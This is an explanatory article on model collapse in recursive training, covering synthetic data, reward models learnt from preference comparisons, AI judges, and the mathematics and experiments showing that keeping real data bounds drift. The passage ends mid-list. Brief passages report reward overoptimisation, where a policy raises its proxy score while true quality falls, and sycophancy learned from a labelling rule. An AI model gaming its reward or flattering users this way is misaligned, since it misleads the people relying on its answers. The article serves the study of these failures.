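# Keeping human data in recursive training to prevent drift in generative models and reward models

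## Recursive training and reward models

Recursive training means training a series of models, each of which learns partly or wholly from the output of earlier ones. Language model developers now routinely have existing models write questions, answer them and judge which of two answers is better, then train the next model on the results. Text, images or labels that a model produces are called synthetic data. Real data comes from the source a model should learn, which for a language model usually means people. Errors tend to compound from one round to the next when synthetic data replaces real data, and researchers call the bad cases "model collapse". The errors often stay bounded if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it.

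Most of the research behind those two statements concerns models that generate text or images. Developers also depend on reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer and stand in for human judgment while another model trains. A reward model can also drift when its estimates move away from the judgments it should represent. But reward models learn from labels, so it is much less obvious what keeping the human data means for them.

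### From a model to the next model's training data

A generative model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and produces new ones by drawing from those probabilities. A language model does this one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be part of a word). Developers fit it to a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters so that it gives more probability to the word that actually came next. If "the cat sat on the" continues with "mat" in 60 passages and with "sofa" in 40, a well-fitted model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. To sample from the model, a program draws a word according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

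Sampled text then ends up in later training sets. Some of it gets there by accident, because developers gather text from the web, where people publish model output. Developers add much of it on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the training that follows the first pass over web text, describes how models write new prompts, rewrite old ones, answer them, compare the answers and filter out the poor ones. Synthetic datasets have grown quickly, from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca, an early example from 2023, to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, from 2025.

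The Allen Institute for AI trained the smaller reasoning version of its open model Olmo 3 on nearly 2.3 million examples in which other models had written out the reasoning, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). Where a program could test an answer, as with code, the developers kept only the responses that passed. Each round in which developers train a model and then use it to produce data for the next model is one generation.

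### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A model that has only learned to continue web text is a poor assistant, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question. But people can usually tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either, so developers show them a prompt and two responses and ask them to choose. For InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the documentation for six families of models, describes how OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs, so that nine responses without ties yielded 36 comparisons. Each label records only which response was judged better, so the winner of a pair may still be wrong.

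The reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and a response. The standard way to connect rewards with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

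If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.37, or 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To fit the reward model, developers start from the choices people made and adjust the model to make those choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so an unexpected label changes the scores more than an expected one. The formula also allows for disagreement. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the best fit is a gap of 1, which reflects the 27 who prefer B as well.

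The last stage trains the policy, the language model that people will eventually use. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preferences. Because it is only a proxy, a policy can keep raising its score while the true quality of its answers falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

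Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still uses an implicit reward, proportional to the logarithm of a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Errors in the labels therefore affect the policy with or without a separate reward model.

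None of this is necessary where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. For other tasks, the two dominant forms of supervision are preference comparisons and rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading a response), according to *JudgmentBench* (2026).

### Who supplies the labels

The Bradley–Terry formula does not require a person to make the choice. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads a prompt, two responses and a principle from a written list, and picks the response that fits the principle better. A model in this role is called an AI judge. In the first version, Anthropic trained its reward model on the judge's labels for harmlessness and on human labels for helpfulness. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that the method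 replaces the probability that a human prefers response A with the probability that an AI judge does, and leaves every later step unchanged. The review also reports that AI labels have matched human ones on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue.

The extent of the replacement is unclear because the largest developers disclose less than they used to. The early projects in Chalkidis's survey used between 50,000 and 200,000 human comparisons, and Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023. A year later, Meta wrote that most of its training data for Llama 3 came from models. The 2025 reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how, or whether, human comparisons enter training. This omission is not strong evidence that developers have stopped using them. Anthropic stated in the Claude 4 report that it works with firms whose workers select preferred outputs, but gave no numbers.

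Open projects are easier to inspect, and some use almost no human comparisons. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers built 200,000 preference pairs by taking one response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, and always labeling the large model's response as better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the non-reasoning version used 125,000 pairs of that type, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations. Even when people do the judging, they mostly judge synthetic text. In the data behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an open reward model, over 99% of the samples contain a model-written prompt or response.

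The leading companies seem to have replaced fewer human labels with AI labels. Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but says the exact balance of human and AI data in the latest models is unknown. The safest reading is that AI labels are the default in open research and common in industry, and that the leading companies still use human labels in quantities outsiders cannot check.

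Price is the main reason for the shift. Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a label from a capable AI judge at less than one cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, which buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons at $1 to $10 each. An AI judge could label 500,000 comparisons for under $5,000.

Human labels can be much cheaper for simple tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, about eight cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. But developers most want specialised professionals, and Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that they are paid $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour, a six-minute comparison costs $10.

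AI labels are cheaper than human labels but often disagree with them. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compared an AI judge's labels with the votes of visitors to Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. The judge matched the human vote 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the disagreement surely comes from the visitors' own inconsistency, so 32% can't be taken as the judge's error rate. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a judge's bias.

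### Three loops

Discussions of models that learn from models often run together three processes that go wrong in different places.

In one case, a generator trains on its own text. If a model continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat" 60% of the time, 100 continuations drawn from it might by chance contain "mat" 64 times and "sofa" 36 times. A model trained only on those continuations would put the probability of "mat" at 64%, and the share of "mat" in its own samples would vary around 64%. The original text behind the 60% figure would no longer have any influence. The error here is in the generated text, and human text would correct it.

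In another, a reward model trains on labels that came from an AI judge or an earlier reward model. Suppose a judge adds half a point to the longer of two equally good responses. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it picks the longer one 62% of the time, and a reward model that fits those labels well learns the same bonus. If that reward model then labels the next batch by choosing whichever response scores higher, the longer response wins every pair of equally good responses, and the next reward model learns a much larger bonus for length. This happens even if people wrote every response in the batch, because the error is in the labels.

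Blank and colleagues tested a single round of a similar process. They measured a form of sycophancy, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects to it. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after it. The preference pairs contained no overt instance of this behaviour, but the large model whose responses were always preferred was 22.5 times as prone to it as the small model whose responses were always rejected. Training only on pairs from these two models gave a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels without changing the text, the rate fell to 0.6%. This is strong evidence that the trait came from the labelling rule, although the experiment did not test the effect over several generations.

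The remaining loop involves the policy, whose new responses become the next items for comparison. For example, people might first compare answers written in plain paragraphs, and the policy, after training on their choices, might start to answer in tables. The old comparisons would still be accurate, but they wouldn't show which of two tables is better, so the reward model would have to guess even if people had supplied every label so far. Lambert reports that practitioners therefore try to collect comparisons on responses from the current family of models. Vendors deliver these comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta collected them in 14 stages for Llama 2.

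Real training pipelines combine these loops. In one stage of training Alibaba's Qwen2, a reward model picked the best and worst of the policy's new responses, and the policy then trained on those pairs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that OpenAI unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training ChatGPT for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to responses without it. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a cycle in which model-written responses go back into training and strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI did not quantify how much of the increase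 came from the reused text and how much from the original reward.

Goblins are easy to filter out once someone notices them. A slight preference for length or agreement is harder to see, and the only independent check on it is what people write and prefer. Human data is also the expensive part of the process, so developers need to know which of it to keep in each loop, and how much.

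## What goes wrong when synthetic data replaces real data

Removing human data after the first round is the simplest way to see what it contributes. Under replacement, developers fit the first model to real data, then fit each later model only to a new synthetic dataset drawn from the model before it. Each later model can therefore learn about the real data only through the previous model.

Few developers would train a whole series of models this way, but most early research on model collapse assumed that synthetic data replaces real data. Two very small models are enough to show how the errors build up.

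### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose the real data follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ, its centre, and variance σ², a measure of its spread. In each generation, a program draws n values from the current distribution, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these to define the next distribution. With the standard formulas, both estimates are correct on average.

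The mean still moves, because the average of n random values is rarely exactly μ. The expected squared error of one estimate is σ²/n. Each generation starts from the previous generation's estimate and adds an independent error, so the mean follows a random walk that is as likely to go up as down. Nothing corrects earlier errors, so after t generations the expected squared error is tσ²/n. With 100 values per generation, it reaches σ² after 100 generations, which corresponds to an error of one standard deviation.

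The variance behaves differently because its errors multiply. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but repeating this usually shrinks it. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. With 100 values per generation, the median variance falls by about 1% each time, to roughly 37% of the original after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

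Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved the general result for a fixed sample size. The variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, traced this growth to the wandering mean, since the shrinking variance can only add a limited amount to the distance. In a single run, the wandering also slows down because a narrower curve gives smaller errors in the mean, and the fitted curve usually ends up as a narrow spike in the wrong place.

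Averages over many runs can hide this. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, kept the mean fixed and re-estimated only the variance, using 100 values per generation, in 10,000 runs. The variance started at 1. It was below 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 generations and in over 70% after 500. Yet the average squared error rose above 12,000, mostly because the variance became enormous in a very few runs, exceeding 10,000 in the most extreme one. Developers train one series of models rather than 10,000, so the typical outcome matters more to them than the average.

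### Outcomes that never come back

A language model chooses among separate tokens, so a closer analogy is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose "windowsill" follows "the cat sat on the" one time in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 continuations has a 37% chance of containing no "windowsill". If that happens, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it again.

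The word might instead turn up two or three times and become more common, and its expected share never changes. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that, for single-word frequencies, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process from population genetics, which describes how gene variants spread or vanish by chance in a finite population. Rare words disappear first, even though nothing selects against them, because their frequencies start close to zero and a word that reaches zero cannot return.

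The process stops only when a single outcome has all the probability. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this total collapse in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* and prove that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial probability. If "mat" starts at 60%, it becomes the only possible continuation in 60% of such series.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that total collapse takes a number of generations proportional to n·log(k), where n is the number of samples per generation and k is the number of equally likely outcomes at the start. This estimate is reasonable when k is small but too long when k is large. Each sample is a copy of one in the previous generation, and a standard result in population genetics is that all n samples trace back to a single ancestor after about 2n generations on average. Only one outcome can remain by then, however large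 k was. For 1,000 samples and 100 outcomes, n·log(k) is about 4,600 generations, but the true average is about 2,000. The simulations by Seddik and colleagues also gave collapse times roughly proportional to n.

This correction doesn't affect the main way Schaeffer and colleagues use the estimate. The public web holds on the order of a quadrillion tokens of text, and with n that large, developers could train trillions of models before total collapse. But rare outcomes vanish much earlier.

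In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025), Benati, Londei and colleagues simulated repeated resampling of 100 outcomes of unequal probability, with a million samples per generation. The first outcome disappeared after 46 generations on average, while total collapse would take on the order of two million. Their formula gives the probability that an outcome has vanished by generation t as exp(−2np/t), where n is the number of samples per generation and p is the outcome's initial probability. An outcome that starts with about 100 copies in the sample has a 14% chance of vanishing within 100 generations, and one that starts with 10 copies has an 82% chance. The formula also accurately predicted the first disappearance when they repeatedly retrained a small neural network on its own predictions.

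The size of the whole corpus may also be the wrong value for n. Seddik and colleagues point out that a language model has to estimate separate probabilities for each context, and most contexts are rare. If a phrase occurs only 20 times in each generation's data, its continuations could lose all their variety in about 40 generations. Real networks share information between similar contexts, which probably slows this loss, but even a quadrillion tokens may not protect every phrase equally.

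### Experiments on text and images

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, and their 2024 article in *Nature* made it widely known. They separate early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They consider finite sampling the main cause, but two other errors can contribute. A model may be too simple to represent the data, as when someone fits one bell curve to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others.

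Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

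The researchers measured perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Training on generated text instead raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, so the later models were clearly worse but had still learned much of the task. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

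The text looked worse than these scores suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some that the original model would never have produced. Repetition was common but doesn't explain the damage, because perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repeated phrases.

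The experiment shows that a realistic procedure degrades a small model, but not how much of the damage came from sampling error. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so each generation favoured common phrasing. The prompts also came from real Wikipedia text throughout.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, separated the two effects in image models. They trained each new model from scratch on images produced by earlier generations. With ordinary random sampling, quality and variety declined. Faint cross-hatched marks on generated faces grew stronger each time, and handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

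Image generators usually have a setting that makes pictures more polished but less varied. When the researchers used it, quality held up but variety fell even faster. The digits stayed legible, but the examples of each numeral started to look the same. Anyone who checked only the quality of individual images would have missed this loss of variety. People tend to publish their best-looking results, so training on images made with this setting is probably closer to training on what ends up on the web.

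Schaeffer and colleagues object that replacement is unrealistic, since existing web data remains available after a model is trained. This is a good objection to forecasts about models that train on web text, but it is weaker for the later stages of training, where developers sometimes build an entire dataset from model output.

### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, which fall into three families.

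| What researchers measure | Collapse means that |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | error rises rapidly and severely |
| Error on real data | error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone |
| Error on real data | error grows without limit over the generations |
| Shape of the distribution | variance shrinks towards zero |
| Shape of the distribution | distinct groups in the data disappear or blur together |
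| Shape of the distribution | rare cases disappear |
| Shape of the distribution | the model produces things the real source never would |
| Value of additional data | error no longer falls with more data at the rate expected for real data |

Researchers can read the same results accurately and still disagree about whether they show collapse, because they define collapse differently. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the original photographs of faces and added synthetic ones in each generation. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen. A group led by Matthias Gerstgrasser concluded from the same figure that keeping the data had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

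Developers benefit from knowing what kind of damage has occurred. A model can lose rare cases while its overall variety hardly changes, because a continuation that appears once in 1,000 passages contributes little to it. Random drift differs from run to run, so the average of many independent runs would stay near the truth. Systematic bias, such as beam search's preference for common phrasing, pushes every run in the same direction.

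### Whether larger synthetic samples help

One remedy is to generate more synthetic data each time, which is cheap and reduces random error. Xu and colleagues worked out how fast the samples must grow to keep the error bounded over endless generations.

Take the Gaussian again, with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean. Developers start with n real values, and synthetic generation t contains c(t) times as many. The expected squared error of the mean is then:

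(1/n) × (1 + 1/c(1) + 1/c(2) + 1/c(3) + …)

If every generation is the same size, each term equals 1 and the error grows steadily. If the size grows in proportion to t, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. After 1,000 synthetic generations, the error is about 8.5/n. If the size grows in proportion to t², the error never exceeds about 2.6/n. Doubling the sample each time keeps the error below 2/n, which is twice the error of the first model.

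In general, the sample size at generation t must grow like t^(1+s) for some s above zero, which is faster than linearly. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) had already found this for the Gaussian in *The Curse of Recursion*, and Xu and colleagues extended it to a broad class of unbiased estimators. If the sample grows as t², the hundredth synthetic generation needs 10,000 times as much data as the original set.

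A biased estimator can need a faster-growing sample because its errors don't cancel. After 100 steps of length 0.1, a random walk is typically about 1 unit from its start, but steps that all go in the same direction cover 10 units. For many estimators, the bias shrinks as the sample size n grows. If it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, the condition stays the same. If it shrinks only like 1/√n, the sample must grow faster than t². If the bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, no growth rate prevents collapse.

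Xu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating a mean that have the same expected squared error in a single generation, so they would look equally good in a single-generation test. One has only random error, while half of the other's squared error comes from a constant bias in one direction. After 100 generations, the expected squared error in each coordinate is 1 for the unbiased method and about 50 for the biased one.

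Even the best schedule only preserves what the first model learned. With infinitely large synthetic samples, every later model would be an exact copy of the first, including its mistakes. Xu and colleagues proved that, when estimating a Gaussian mean, a later model always has less than a 50% chance of being closer to the truth than the first. Larger samples can therefore slow the damage from replacement, but they can't supply information that the original data lacked or correct a fixed bias.

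### Warning signs before perplexity rises

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the usual measures reveal the damage early enough for developers to stop. Zhang tracked perplexity alongside entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is low when the model is almost certain of each next token.

In five runs with a small model trained on simple children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of generation 4, and perplexity passed five times its lowest value at a median of generation 6. Entropy crossed its threshold first in every run.

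A run with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, shows why perplexity can mislead:

| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 |

Perplexity improved for the first two generations, while entropy was already falling. Perplexity averages over all the text, so common words dominate it, and a model can get worse at rare words without much effect on the score.

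But the two-generation lead depends on the thresholds. In the GPT-2 run, entropy didn't fall below half its starting value until generation 4, when perplexity had already more than doubled from its low. Entropy's steady fall from the first generation is better evidence of an early warning than the exact lead time. The story experiment also phased in synthetic data over several generations. Its sampling settings favoured probable words, so the fall in entropy reflects a systematic bias as well as finite samples.

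Drift is harder to repair when it is detected late. Zhang took models from different generations of one run and briefly retrained them on a mixture with 0.5% real data. The generation 2 model recovered to a perplexity of 64, but the generation 8 model only reached 124. With 10% real data and four times as many training steps, all the models recovered to between 37 and 41.

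## Why keeping the original data limits the error

Under accumulation, developers train each model on the real data plus the output of every earlier model. If every batch is the same size, real data makes up half of the second model's training set, a tenth of the tenth model's and a thousandth of the thousandth model's. Keeping the real data still limits the error as its share shrinks, so accumulation does more than delay the damage.

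In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved that, in linear regression, keeping the original data limits the expected error to about 1.64 times the first model's error, however many generations follow.

### How accumulation dilutes new errors

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, such as a flat's rent from its size, age and distance to the centre. Suppose there are d inputs, and each real label equals the true weighted sum plus random noise with variance σ². Researchers fit the weights to T examples by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. Because the labels are noisy, the fitted weights w₁ miss the true weights w* by a random amount e₁:

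w₁ = w* + e₁

The first model then labels the same T inputs, and the researchers add new random noise of the same variance. Fitting this synthetic batch alone would give w₁ + e₂, where e₂ comes from the new noise. But the second model trains on both batches, and because the inputs are the same, the joint fit is the average of the two separate fits:

w₂ = ½w₁ + ½(w₁ + e₂) = w₁ + e₂/2

For the third model, the two old batches make up two-thirds of the data, and their joint fit is w₂:

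w₃ = ⅔w₂ + ⅓(w₂ + e₃) = w₂ + e₃/3

Each new batch is a smaller part of the total data, so the noise from generation i is multiplied by 1/i. After n generations, the model's weights are w* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n.

The test error is the expected squared error on new inputs, leaving out the noise in the labels themselves. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, a single fit has a test error of σ²d/(T−d−1). The errors e₁, e₂ and so on are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up, and a weight of 1/i becomes 1/i²:

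test error under accumulation = σ²d/(T−d−1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, but never exceeds it. Under replacement, every generation adds its error at full weight, so the factor is n.

The equations for w₂ and w₃ also show a limit of accumulation. Each model's estimate includes the whole of the previous model's estimate, so the first model's error e₁ is carried through every generation. Keeping the old data reduces the effect of the noise that later generations add, but it doesn't move later models back towards the truth.

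*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) compares accumulation with training on only the real data when estimating a mean. If no new real data arrives, accumulation ends with 1.64 times the variance of an estimate from the original set. A developer who could pick out the real examples would therefore do better to train on them alone. In practice, developers often can't tell which examples are synthetic, or they want synthetic data because a stronger model wrote it or a program checked it. The formula doesn't account for either of those benefits.

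### Why a larger synthetic set is not enough

An accumulated dataset grows every generation, so its advantage might come from its size alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues credit Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe with pointing out a control for this. In it, generation i trains on i × T examples, as many as under accumulation, but the latest model labels all of them.

The control replaces all the data each generation, with a sample size that grows in proportion to the generation number. As with the Gaussian mean, the factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of n. Accumulation does better because only the newest T labels carry new noise, while the control redraws the noise in every label each generation.

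If σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the first model has a test error of σ²d/(T−d−1) = 10/100 = 0.1.

| Generation | Replacement | Equally large, all synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.164 |

Most of the damage under accumulation happens early. The second generation adds 0.025, while generations 11 to 100 together add less than 0.009.

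### Experiments on stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied regression to explain what they had already seen in neural networks. They had trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. For each generation, they trained a new model from scratch with one pass through the data, then used it to generate a dataset as large as the original.

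The loss is cross-entropy on held-out stories from the original collection. It is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better, and a rise of 0.69 doubles the perplexity.

| Model | First model | Fourth model, accumulation | Fourth model, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9 million, cautious sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
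| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The researchers also ran the control on the first model in the table. An equally large but purely synthetic dataset gave a loss of 2.18 in the fourth generation, better than replacement but far worse than accumulation. This is good evidence that accumulation's advantage doesn't come from the size of the dataset.

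Under accumulation, the loss fell, which the regression formula doesn't predict. The most likely reason is longer training, since one pass through four batches involves four times as many updates as one pass through a single batch. In a run with a fifth of the stories, the first model had a loss of 2.56, and the fourth model trained on accumulated data had a loss of 2.28. But training the first model for three passes on the original stories alone lowered its loss to 1.99. Accumulation avoided damage here, but there is little sign that the synthetic stories taught the models anything.

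In the row with cautious sampling, the researchers used a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words, so the synthetic text had a systematic bias as well as random noise. With replacement, the loss had reached 9.85 by the tenth generation. Accumulation kept it at 1.75 in the fourth generation, although four generations are too few to show whether a small bias would build up later.

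GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so it isn't human text. It still works as a fixed source from which later models can drift. But because it uses a kindergarten vocabulary, it probably has fewer rare cases for later models to lose than ordinary writing does.

The group trained a diffusion model, which builds its output by removing noise in steps, on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. Over eight generations, the test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, it jumped in the first synthetic generation and then changed little, unlike the steady growth in the regression formula.

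The experiment on faces gave the least favourable result. It used CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them. Under replacement, the model ended up generating practically the same face every time. Accumulation slowed the damage a great deal, but the error kept rising. Generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they almost never had glasses or accessories. The model could still represent glasses, because it could reconstruct a real photograph of someone wearing them.

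In an earlier image experiment led by Gonzalo Martínez, the models deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that this seems to have happened only when each synthetic batch was twice as large as all the data before it. Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because large batches average out their own noise. When the regression argument is applied to batches that grow this quickly, the error levels off at about 1.33 times the first model's. A systematic flaw in the generated images would fit better, since a larger batch gives such a flaw more weight without averaging it out.

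### The bell curve again

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, tested accumulation in three settings that other researchers had used to demonstrate collapse. In one, a Gaussian is repeatedly fitted to its own samples. When each new set of samples replaces the earlier data, the variance shrinks towards zero and the mean drifts away from its original value.

Under accumulation, both settle down. If each generation adds n values and the original variance is σ₀², the expected variance approaches:

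σ₀² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

The expected squared error of the mean approaches σ₀² minus the expected variance that remains in the limit. The fraction of the variance that remains is the sine of π/√n divided by π/√n. For n = 10, π/√n is about 0.993 and its sine is about 0.838, so 84% of the variance remains and the squared error of the mean levels off at 0.157σ₀². For n = 100, 98.4% of the variance remains and the squared error levels off at 0.0164σ₀². Under replacement, the median variance had fallen to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations.

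The sine comes from the same kind of dilution as in regression. In expectation, generation t multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/(nt²), and the product of all these factors is the sine expression. With 100 values, the second generation removes 0.25% of the variance and the tenth only 0.01%. For large n, the error of the mean is close to π²/6 × σ₀²/n, which is again 1.64 times the error of the first estimate.

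The second setting was kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. Accumulation kept the error on real data fairly stable, and in some cases lowered it because synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones. But Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that with the simplest choice of bump width, the error may still grow without limit, though very slowly. This is probably because sampling from bumps always spreads the data slightly wider. Errors in a constant direction add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, and because these terms are not squared, their sum has no limit. This matters a great deal when a biased judge supplies the labels.

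For the third setting, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models on HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset from Nvidia. Each generation added about 12,500 examples, so the tenth model trained on about 125,000 under accumulation and 12,500 under replacement. At all three model sizes (2 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters), the loss on real data rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation. These models are much larger than the ones trained on TinyStories, and they were already pretrained on a vast amount of text. This makes the setting closer to what developers do, but may also make the models harder to damage in ten rounds.

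### Beyond one regression problem

The regression proof uses the same inputs in every generation, while users of a real system keep asking new questions. The master's thesis *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) drops this assumption and draws fresh inputs each time. The expected error is then σ²d times the sum of 1/(k(kT−d−1)) over the generations k, which is still finite. In the example with d = 10 and T = 111, the upper limit on the error falls slightly, from 0.164 to 0.160.

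Ott also proves results about single runs, not just averages. The weights converge with probability 1 under accumulation, while the error grows to infinity with probability 1 under replacement with three or more inputs. The threshold is three because a random walk in one or two dimensions keeps coming back near its starting point, but a walk in three or more eventually moves away and never returns.

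Under accumulation, the weights converge to slightly wrong values that differ from run to run. Most of the error comes from the first few generations.

In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extend the limit to a large family of standard statistical models when samples are large. The family includes logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, the Bradley–Terry formula is a logistic regression. The limit therefore also applies to a very simple reward model whose successors learn from labels sampled at its predicted probabilities.

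A model trained on the accumulated set is always at least as accurate as one trained on 61% of the original real examples. If each generation's data replaces the previous data instead, that figure falls to 10% after ten generations.

The proof holds the number of generations fixed while the sample size grows. At generation 10, for instance, real data makes up one tenth of the dataset, however large the dataset becomes. The proof therefore does not cover the case where the number of generations also grows and the share of real data goes to zero.

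### A vanishing real share

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Language model training approximates this. They prove that, under certain conditions, every model's parameters stay within about C/√n of the true ones with high probability, where n is the number of examples per generation and C doesn't depend on the number of generations. So the millionth model can be almost as good as the first, even though only one in a million of its training examples is real.

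The required batch size grows slowly with the number of generations. For a model with ten parameters and 95% confidence, going from ten generations to a million raises it about a hundredfold. Barzilai and Shamir don't give the constant factor, so a developer can't use their theorem to calculate how many examples to collect.

Three conditions do most of the work:

- Every model in the family must give a positive probability to the same set of outcomes.
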